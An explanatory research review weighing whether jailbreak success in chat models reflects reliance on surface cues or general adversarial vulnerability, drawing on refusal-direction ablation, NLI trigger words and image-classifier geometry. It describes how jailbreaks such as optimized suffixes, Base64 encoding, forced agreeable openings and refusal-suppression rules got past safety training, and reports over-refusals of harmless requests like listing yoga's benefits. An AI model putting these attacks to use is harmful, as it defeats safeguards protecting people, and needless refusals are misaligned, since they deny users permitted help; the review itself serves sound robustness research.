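# What jailbreak success shows: reliance on surface cues or adversarial vulnerability

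## Two explanations for a refusal that fails

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. Developers train these models to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release, and researchers have studied them since.

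Some jailbreaks add a string to the prompt that looks like noise. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, complied with none of the harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, when they were given plainly. When an automated search built a string for each request and added it to the prompt, the model complied with 34.5%. Llama-2 is old, but *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) says current models also typically refuse harmful requests under ordinary prompting and remain vulnerable to added strings, altered tokens and paraphrases.

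A single successful jailbreak is consistent with two common explanations. The shortcut explanation is that the model learned to refuse prompts with certain surface features instead of learning the rule its developers intended, and the added string disturbed those features. The vulnerability explanation is that the model learned the rule well enough for ordinary use, but failed because almost every neural network fails on inputs that someone has searched for to defeat it.

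### How a model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers train it to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The model is a network of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. After a round of predictions, an algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months.

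A pretrained language model continues text plausibly and, as Millière points out in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, has no particular disposition to refuse anything. Refusal comes from further training. In instruction tuning, developers show the model example requests with suitable responses to imitate. In preference training, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their judgements. Developers then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

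Developers supply examples and comparisons rather than installing the rule itself. Training then produces a mapping from requests to refusing or complying that fits this data reasonably well, and this mapping is the model's safety policy. Many different mappings fit the same examples, so the examples alone don't determine which one a given model has.

An attacker who has a model's weights can also use gradients, keeping the weights fixed and estimating how changes to the prompt would alter the chance of compliance. This works less well on text than on images because text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

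Researchers can also look inside the model. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a prompt. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and many researchers hypothesize that concepts correspond to directions in that space. To find out what the activations encode, such as whether a request was harmful, researchers train a simple classifier on them, called a probe.

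Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They computed this direction, r, at many layers and token positions and kept the candidate that worked best. They then erased r by replacing every activation x with x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Across 13 open chat models, this largely disabled refusal of harmful requests. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. An adversarial string found by search suppressed this refusal direction, while a random string did not. This shows where the string acts but not why refusal fails there, since a crude cue detector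 and a sound judgement of harm could both feed the same direction.

### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions change, it does no better than random guessing because it learned location rather than shape.

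Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. Test scores therefore can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A model that refuses 99% of a familiar set of harmful requests may be using either one.

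For refusal, the most obvious shortcut is vocabulary. If most harmful training requests contain alarming words and most harmless ones do not, a model can do well by reacting to the words. Refusals of safe requests provide some evidence of this. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) cites XSTest, a test for such refusals, which attributes them to "lexical overfitting", meaning sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) documents a related and widespread shortcut in guard models, the separate classifiers that check conversations for harm. Cues of refusal distort these models' verdicts on harmfulness, which the paper finds consistent with an imbalance in their training data. Both results give the shortcut explanation some empirical support, but neither shows that a chat model's refusals depend entirely on such cues.

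An adversarial example is an input altered by search to make a model err, even though the model does well on ordinary inputs. A model is adversarially vulnerable if such inputs exist for it, whatever rule it has learned. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that it is almost always possible to construct one for any trained network and any chosen behaviour. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports no known case of a machine learning system on a non-trivial task withstanding a well-resourced attack, even among game-playing programs of superhuman strength.

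These two bodies of work suggest opposite starting assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers never to credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. On that advice, researchers should put little trust in a model that refuses well on familiar tests, and a jailbreak confirms the suspicion that it relies on a shortcut. But if nearly every network breaks under a determined search, then a break was likely all along and is weak evidence of what this particular network learned. Both points seem right, so choosing between the explanations requires evidence other than the break itself.

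The word "adversarial" also covers more for language models than it did for image classifiers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) explains that robustness for a classifier usually means that its label stays the same under a small change to the input, while for a language model it means that the output stays safe whatever the prompt. Because the change no longer has to be small, a jailbreak may be a completely different text from the plain request, and a failure that would once have counted as poor generalization now counts as adversarial.

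The concepts also overlap in substance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, because the tiny changes alter patterns that the network uses to classify. A model can both rely on shortcuts and be vulnerable to adversarial search, so the useful question is which one explains a given failure.

Papers usually summarize these experiments with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge rates as harmful within the allowed number of attempts. The rate depends a good deal on that number. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested a range of attacks on 32 harmful prompts. The best single attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded for 94% of the prompts, and the best on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 succeeded for 84%. Counting a prompt as broken if any of 28 attacks worked raised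 the rate to 100% for both models.

### How someone found the input, and why it works

How a jailbreak was produced doesn't show what happens inside the target model, so gibberish from an algorithm isn't necessarily evidence of adversarial vulnerability, nor is a clever prompt from a person necessarily evidence of a shortcut. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists sources of jailbreaks that include role-play prompts handwritten by users, gradient-guided strings, readable prompts evolved over generations, attacker models that revise their own attempts, and random search.

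Wei and colleagues found that requests written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, often got past the refusals of both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. When the researchers had the models themselves look for ways to disguise a request, Claude also came up with Base64. A person and an automated procedure arrived at the same input, so it must succeed for the same reason in both cases.

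A search for jailbreaks keeps any wording that works. If the target model relies on a cue word, the search may well find a way to remove or outweigh that word, and the resulting prompt will look like noise even though it exploits a shortcut. People often use search when they write prompts by hand, too. A commenter on the February 2026 forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* observed that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it. If so, its success comes partly from trial and error over wording, not just from the readable trick.

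Failed searches are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a well-known gradient-guided search for strings was ineffective on both models tested, while harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless succeeded 70% of the time. Carlini and colleagues set up cases where brute force showed that an adversarial input existed, and the best text attacks at the time still failed to find it.

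### Causes that fit neither explanation

Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes of safety training, and together they show that the choice between shortcut and vulnerability leaves something out.

They call one explanation mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training does not address. Base64 is their clearest example. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the 32 prompts in plain form and with 34% under the main Base64 attack. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% under the same attack, but 91% of its responses were unclear, and the researchers concluded that it could not understand the encoded text. Its low compliance rate is therefore not evidence of better safety training.

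Mismatched generalization resembles a shortcut, because the policy works on familiar inputs and fails on unfamiliar ones, but it is a weaker claim. A shortcut means that the model relies on a wrong cue, whereas mismatched generalization requires only a gap in training coverage, which could exist even if the model had learned a good rule for the inputs that training covered. The gap can also lie in subject matter, in which case an ordinary question can expose it without a search algorithm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the safety training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The harmful response rate on that topic was 24.2% before the study's training method reduced it to 3.8%.

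*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds lack of robustness as a further cause. The paper locates it in regions of harmful content where there are too few training examples to protect against perturbation. This definition makes lack of robustness hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization, since both result from missing data. But the strong form of the vulnerability explanation is that hostile inputs exist even where the data are plentiful.

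The other failure mode, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt sets the aims of a model's training against each other. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. A conflict between these aims is neither a shortcut nor a weakness that only a search would expose. One attack in *Jailbroken* asks the model to open its answer in an agreeable way. The instruction looks harmless, so the training to follow instructions favours obeying it. A refusal would be very unlikely text after such an opening, so pre-training favours continuing with the answer. The attack succeeded on 22% of the prompts with GPT-4, against 6% when the researchers replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. Another attack set rules for the wording that excluded the usual forms of refusal. It succeeded on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. These comparisons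 indicate that the attacks worked because of what the instructions said.

A model that fails in this way may still recognize the harm. Millière argues that conflicts of this kind are at the core of many successful jailbreaks. He points out that models can usually identify a user's absurd story as implausible when asked directly, and that some effective prompts contain no such story, so he rejects the explanation that the model simply fails to notice the absurdity. He thinks models lack the capacity to weigh one norm against another. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, which rewards staying close to the pre-trained model even during safety training. They had to test this without access to the models' internals, because neither company had released its model's weights.

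The February 2026 post uses the same observation to defend the shortcut explanation. Its author argues that models learned "narrow proxies" for the rule, and dismisses the vulnerability explanation in a footnote because models "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". But that behavior doesn't rule out vulnerability. *HARC* (2026) compared the direction for harmfulness with the direction for refusal in two open models. In Llama-3.1-8B the two diverge most in the late layers, and the paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the signal of harm is present. A model under such an attack would also seem to know the rule and break it, even if its judgement of harm were sound. Competing objectives would produce the same appearance. Commenters on the post suggested other explanations, including a shift into another persona and gullibility, where the model accepts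 a false story that would justify an answer if it were true.

### Why the choice matters

A model that relies on a surface cue to decide what to refuse should fail on unusual requests even when nobody is attacking it, and should refuse harmless requests that contain the cue. A model whose only defect is adversarial vulnerability should handle unusual requests about as well as familiar ones, and fail mainly when someone looks for a failure. If competing objectives are the cause, the model should tend to fail wherever a prompt sets helpfulness against safety, whether or not anyone is looking for a failure.

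The two explanations call for different remedies. Broader training data should help if the model relies on a shortcut, and developers can find the gaps with varied, non-adversarial tests. For adversarial vulnerability, the remedy is to make successful attacks harder to find. Another commenter on the forum post compared this to cryptography, where an input that defeats the system always exists (the correct key) and security depends on how hard it is to find.

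Training against one form of attack can create a shortcut. Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack they tried on Claude v1.3 failed, and they cited evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But the model also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse in response to the format.

Some failures on unusual but undisguised input are well documented. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that in many languages, models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly at the layer where refusal arises. This supports the shortcut explanation, or at least mismatched generalization, because a translated request is still an ordinary request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes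 get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Success through rephrasing is direct evidence on whether models rely on surface cues. Success through smaller steps is weaker evidence, because each step may be harmless by itself, and a model that judged every message correctly would still answer.

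## Trigger words in sentence-pair classifiers: an attack that exposed a shortcut

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) traced a successful attack to a shortcut in models that were much smaller than ChatGPT and had a much simpler job. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, they searched for single words that would make a classifier fail on almost any input, then compared those words with the classifier's training data.

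The classifiers performed natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or might be true (neutral). Suppose the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. This entails that at least three people are on the dock, contradicts the claim that she takes no money for the sticks, and leaves open whether she sells them to support her family (neutral).

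### Clues in the training data

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 training pairs of this kind. Its makers showed photo captions to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type.

This procedure left clues to the correct label in the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine it. Yet the classifier chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

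Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artifacts and trace them to the habits of people writing quickly. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a cause, and an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The example in the workers' instructions contained "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

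The fault is in how words are distributed across the labels, not in any single example, so it is hard to repair. If the dataset's makers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a new clue that the label is neutral or entailment.

The test examples came from the same workers and contained the same clues, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. ESIM, a strong model of the time that also read the premise, scored 92.6% on the examples that classifier got right and 71.3% on the rest. This gap already suggested that ESIM used a shortcut, although the second group may also have been harder for other reasons.

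### One word against every input

Wallace and colleagues came to the same models as attackers. They looked for one word, w, to place in front of every hypothesis, and chose it to minimize

average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(w; x))

Here f is the classifier, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L is a loss that is small when the classifier gives that label. Testing every word in the vocabulary on the classifier would be slow, so the search uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would lower the loss, tries the most promising words on a batch of examples, and repeats.

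On entailment pairs, putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut the accuracy of three classifiers from about 90% to 0.03%, 0.15% and 0.50%. The third classifier was not used in the search for trigger words, so the weakness was not limited to the models that supplied the gradients. On neutral pairs, the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 64 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model. The average drops on contradiction pairs were much smaller, at 8 to 19 points.

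Wallace and colleagues call these words universal adversarial triggers. (In work on refusals, a trigger word is something narrower, a word that sounds dangerous and may prompt a refusal.)

Like a successful jailbreak, this result alone doesn't favour either explanation, because the search could have found words that disrupt the network's predictions for reasons unrelated to the data.

### From attack to diagnosis

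To find out whether the words were artifacts, Wallace and colleagues borrowed a statistic from Gururangan and colleagues, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero for an uninformative word and positive for a word that favours the label.

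In an invented dataset of 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, a cue word appears in 300 hypotheses, 270 of which are contradictions. So p(word, label) is 270/30,000 = 0.009, p(word) is 0.01 and p(label) is 1/3. The ratio is 2.7, and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.99. A rare word that appears three times, always in contradictions, scores even higher, at 1.10, though three occurrences are weak evidence. Both studies therefore add 100 to every count of a word with a label, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

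| Invented word | In entailment | In neutral | In contradiction | PMI with contradiction | After adding 100 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue word | 15 | 15 | 270 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Rare word | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Evenly spread word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the SNLI hypotheses this way and looked up the words their search had found. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. All ten listed words that pushed classifiers towards contradiction ranked above the 97th percentile, as did eight of the ten that pushed them towards neutral.

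The match was poor for words meant to push classifiers towards entailment. Only five of the ten were above the 95th percentile, and one was at the 22nd. But these words also mostly failed as attacks. Wallace and colleagues suspect that classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed word can't increase the overlap with every premise. Gururangan and colleagues found such a pattern in the data, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

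Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and put words with very high PMI for contradiction directly in front of entailed hypotheses. One classifier's accuracy fell from about 89% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

"No" is a debatable example of a shortcut, since a reader might take it as a denial of the sentence that follows. "Tv" is a much clearer example because it doesn't deny anything. The obvious explanation for why it signals contradiction is that workers used it in sentences they wrote as contradictions.

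These two steps tested the shortcut explanation in opposite directions. The ranking showed that the words that fooled the classifiers were mostly artifacts, and the second experiment showed that artifacts chosen without using the classifier also fooled it. Both results would be expected if the classifier relied on word cues. If the search had merely exploited oddities of the network, its words would be unlikely to cluster at the top of a ranking computed from the data alone, and other words from the top of that ranking would be unlikely to work. Together, the results are therefore much likelier under the shortcut explanation.

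### How well do random words do?

If any stray word could break these classifiers, the success of high-PMI words would mean little. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) attacked an SNLI classifier with words from a gradient-guided search, random words, and words they picked by intuition. The table gives the classifier's remaining accuracy in percent.

| True label and label the attacker wanted | No attack | Searched word | Random word | Hard-coded word |
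|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 91.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Entailment to neutral | 91.0 | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 19.6 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 88.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Neutral to entailment | 88.1 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 95.7 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 79.5 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 89.7 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 79.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

Random words did nearly as well as searched ones in most rows. The name "random" is misleading, though, because Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words from the vocabulary and then selected among them by the classifier's loss, which is a search without gradients. The hard-coded words were also the most effective of a few tries. So the table shows that effective words are common enough to turn up in a sample, not that a typical word is effective. One of the selected "random" words was "no", which Wallace and colleagues had already used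 as an artifact.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, made a similar comparison between gradient search and the most damaging of 256 random word sequences. With five-word sequences, both methods reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to zero. On contradiction pairs, the best random sequence left accuracy at 53.4%, while gradient search reduced it to 13.4%. Random sequences were also much less damaging than gradient search when the task was judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

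Entailment is probably a special case. Entailed hypotheses tend to reuse the premise's words or replace them with more general ones, so almost any specific new word is evidence against entailment. Sometimes that evidence is good. If "zombie" appears in front of a hypothesis about people in a park, a careful reader might also doubt that the premise guarantees it. A fall in accuracy on entailment pairs is therefore weaker evidence of a bad rule than the near-zero figures suggest.

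Neutral pairs give better evidence, because adding a word that the premise doesn't support should leave them neutral. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, adding "nobody" made the classifier label 92% of neutral pairs as contradictions, and adding "sleeping" did the same for 84%. Both words have very high PMI with the contradiction label, and a general sensitivity to stray words wouldn't explain why the errors went to that label.

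One of the failures in the 2026 table supports the same conclusion. The hard-coded word "because" was supposed to move neutral pairs towards entailment, but accuracy on them rose from 88.1% to 95.7%. Gururangan and colleagues had linked "because" to neutral hypotheses, so the word seems to have pushed the classifier further towards "neutral", the answer it already gave for most of these pairs.

Neither comparison includes the average damage from words drawn at random with no selection, which would best answer the objection. If high-PMI words did far more damage than that average, the diagnosis would be secure. They probably did, at least for neutral pairs, given the direction of the errors.

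### Attacks that word counts explain less well

The same check gave a weaker result on a legal task. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. The model was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chat assistants. An eight-token sequence found by search reduced its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. The eight words with the highest PMI for fair clauses reduced it only to about 76%. Using a version of PMI that gives less weight to very rare words reduced it to about 60%.

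Word counts therefore account for at most roughly a third of the damage. The rest might come from adversarial vulnerability, or from a shortcut involving combinations of words, which a ranking of single words would miss.

Wallace and colleagues encountered this second possibility. They also attacked models that answer questions by selecting text from a paragraph, trying to make them select an answer the attacker had inserted. For "why" questions, placing a sequence found by search around the inserted answer succeeded 31.6% of the time on the main model, while the best of twenty sequences built from high-PMI words never succeeded. High-PMI words did better on the other three question types, but for two of them they worked little better than inserting the answer alone.

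Another experiment exposed a different shortcut. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, such as "who" or "when", the attack succeeded every time for three question types and 96% of the time for "why". The models had been choosing text that looked like the right type of answer and largely ignoring the rest of the question. PMI detects only single-word shortcuts, so a poor match with PMI doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended rule.

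### The same check on safety training

A researcher with a chat model's safety data could run a similar test by ranking words by their PMI with refusal, adding the top ones to harmless requests, and checking whether the model refuses. The result would be less complete than for SNLI, because a chat model's policy also depends on pre-training and on comparisons between responses, neither of which consists of requests labelled "refuse" or "comply".

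Outsiders can rarely try even this, because developers seldom publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on disclosure, lists training data among the subjects companies disclose least about. It also reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Access to the model does not fully replace access to its training data. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found trigger words for SNLI classifiers without using any of the dataset, by first generating text that the model strongly assigned to each label. One such word cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.95% to less than 0.6%. But they needed the dataset to compute PMI and show that the generated text reflected artifacts. An outsider attacking a closed chat model, for instance with an optimized suffix, can collect successful inputs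 but has no training data to compare them with.

Some researchers get around this by studying safety training whose data they can inspect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training requests, removed the explicitly harmful words and kept the remaining wording as possible cues. In the models' activations, harmless requests they refused were closer to these cues than harmless requests they answered. Li et al. (2026) studied models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, and found that inserting a single token common in the attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%. Both results show that safety training can produce shortcuts like those learned from SNLI. The developer of a commercial model is much better placed than outside researchers to check whether the model has such shortcuts.

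## Image classifiers that generalize well and still fail under attack

The attack on SNLI classifiers can be traced to a fault in their training data. The main evidence for the other explanation, adversarial vulnerability, comes from image classifiers.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and frogs. Each picture is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, a change people usually can't see. A standard network for ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures in 1,000 classes, scores 76.52%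 on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained one kind of network on CIFAR-10 with and without this defence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Largest change to each number | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
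|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 87.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 83.2 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 61.6 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, at some cost in ordinary accuracy, but larger changes still defeat the network.

These figures show that a network can generalize well to new pictures from the same source and still be vulnerable to attack. But a network that had learned a shortcut instead of the intended rule would pass the same test. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a massive dataset to match pictures with text, is somewhat better evidence. Attackers can fool it too, but it can sort pictures into classes that nobody specified during its training, so a quirk of one small dataset is less likely to explain its success.

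Researchers still disagree about why image classifiers that generalize well fail under attack. Proposed causes include the geometry of high-dimensional space, the training data, chance effects in a single training run, and the way networks store information.

### Errors close to every picture

A picture made of 3,072 numbers is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, which a classifier divides into regions, one or more for each label. An adversarial example exists when a region with the wrong label lies very close to that point.

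Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related that distance to a more ordinary weakness, errors on noisy pictures. Suppose someone makes many copies of a picture and adds to each number an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies. If the boundary of the wrong region is flat, the distance d from the original picture to the nearest error is

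d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and in that direction the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many other dimensions there are. A copy crosses the boundary when the noise moves it more than d in that direction, which has probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

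For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise moves the image in every dimension at once, so its typical length in n dimensions is σ√n, which is much longer.

| Input | Dimensions | Distance to nearest error | Typical length of noise | Noise length ÷ error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 2.33σ | 1.7σ | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 2.33σ | 55σ | 24 |
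| Colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 2.33σ | 388σ | 167 |

A classifier that correctly labels 99% of noisy copies of the larger picture therefore has an error 167 times closer to that picture than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise seldom reaches the error because only a tiny part of the noise points towards the boundary, but an attacker can follow the gradient almost straight there.

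Making errors rarer doesn't help much. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, to 4.75σ.

The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error. Most pictures were close to the predicted line. In one example, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. (A search for any wrong label found a much closer one, at 0.024.)

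They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require a flat boundary. If an error region of any shape contains a share μ of the noisy copies (with μ below one half), then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from the typical noisy copy as that error rate allows, so developers can push them further away only by reducing the error rate in noise.

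On this account, a network can be vulnerable without having learned a bad rule, because a small error rate on noisy pictures is enough. This partly supports the vulnerability explanation, but the formula takes the error rate as given and doesn't explain why a network misclassifies noisy pictures that people recognize easily. Reliance on fine texture, for example, might cause those errors.

Some theorems go further and conclude that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier when there are enough dimensions. They assume that the pictures in each class are spread fairly smoothly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. They found that the volume each class occupies decreases at least exponentially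 as dimensions are added. When they put their measurements into one of the best-known theorems, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so it guaranteed nothing.

Yet the pictures did become easier to attack as resolution rose, across four network designs, with and without defences. The number of dimensions clearly matters, but these theorems can't explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

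### How much of image space a network labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues measured the regions themselves. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

PM(c) = { x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of input dimensions, and p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c. To sample from this set, the researchers started with random noise and used gradients to adjust it until the network's confidence passed 90%.

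They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Salvatore and colleagues also computed the ratio for real photographs of each class.

| Network | Dimensions of the input | Real photographs of a class | Inputs the network assigns to the class |
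|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's regions. For CLIP, the region matching a string of gibberish was about as large as the region matching "a photo of a bedroom". Samples from both regions look like noise to a person.

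According to the geometric argument, few images are far from a region that extends in almost every direction, so a photograph of a dog is close to something the network confidently labels "cat". Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and an image consists of D numbers. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region includes the term (D − d)/6, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6. When D is 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for a region with all of them. A change of 8/255 in every number has a squared length of only about 3, so the toy model gets the direction of the effect right but leaves much of its size unexplained.

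If the argument is correct, networks that resist attacks better should have regions with fewer dimensions, and random pictures should be further from those regions. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Samples from these regions still mostly looked like noise, except in classes whose regions had unusually few dimensions. In one network with 71.07% accuracy under attack, samples from regions of 80 to 140 dimensions were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer.

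This evidence is correlational, since nobody reduced the dimension directly and tested whether robustness increased. The measurements of dimension and distance also aren't fully independent. Every sample starts as random noise, which already varies in every dimension. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, its samples stay almost random, which almost guarantees a high measured dimension. One network reached 43.21% accuracy under attack with regions of 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions, so a network can gain a lot of robustness while its regions stay very high-dimensional.

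The measurements complicate the claim that such a network "learned the rule". It sorts photographs of cats and trucks very well, yet it also labels a vast number of noise pictures "cat" with more than 90% confidence. It can't answer "none of these", but it could spread its confidence evenly over the ten classes instead. Whether it learned the rule depends on whether the rule covers only photographs or everything an attacker could submit.

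### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the cause in the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but under attack it stops predicting the label or predicts the wrong one.

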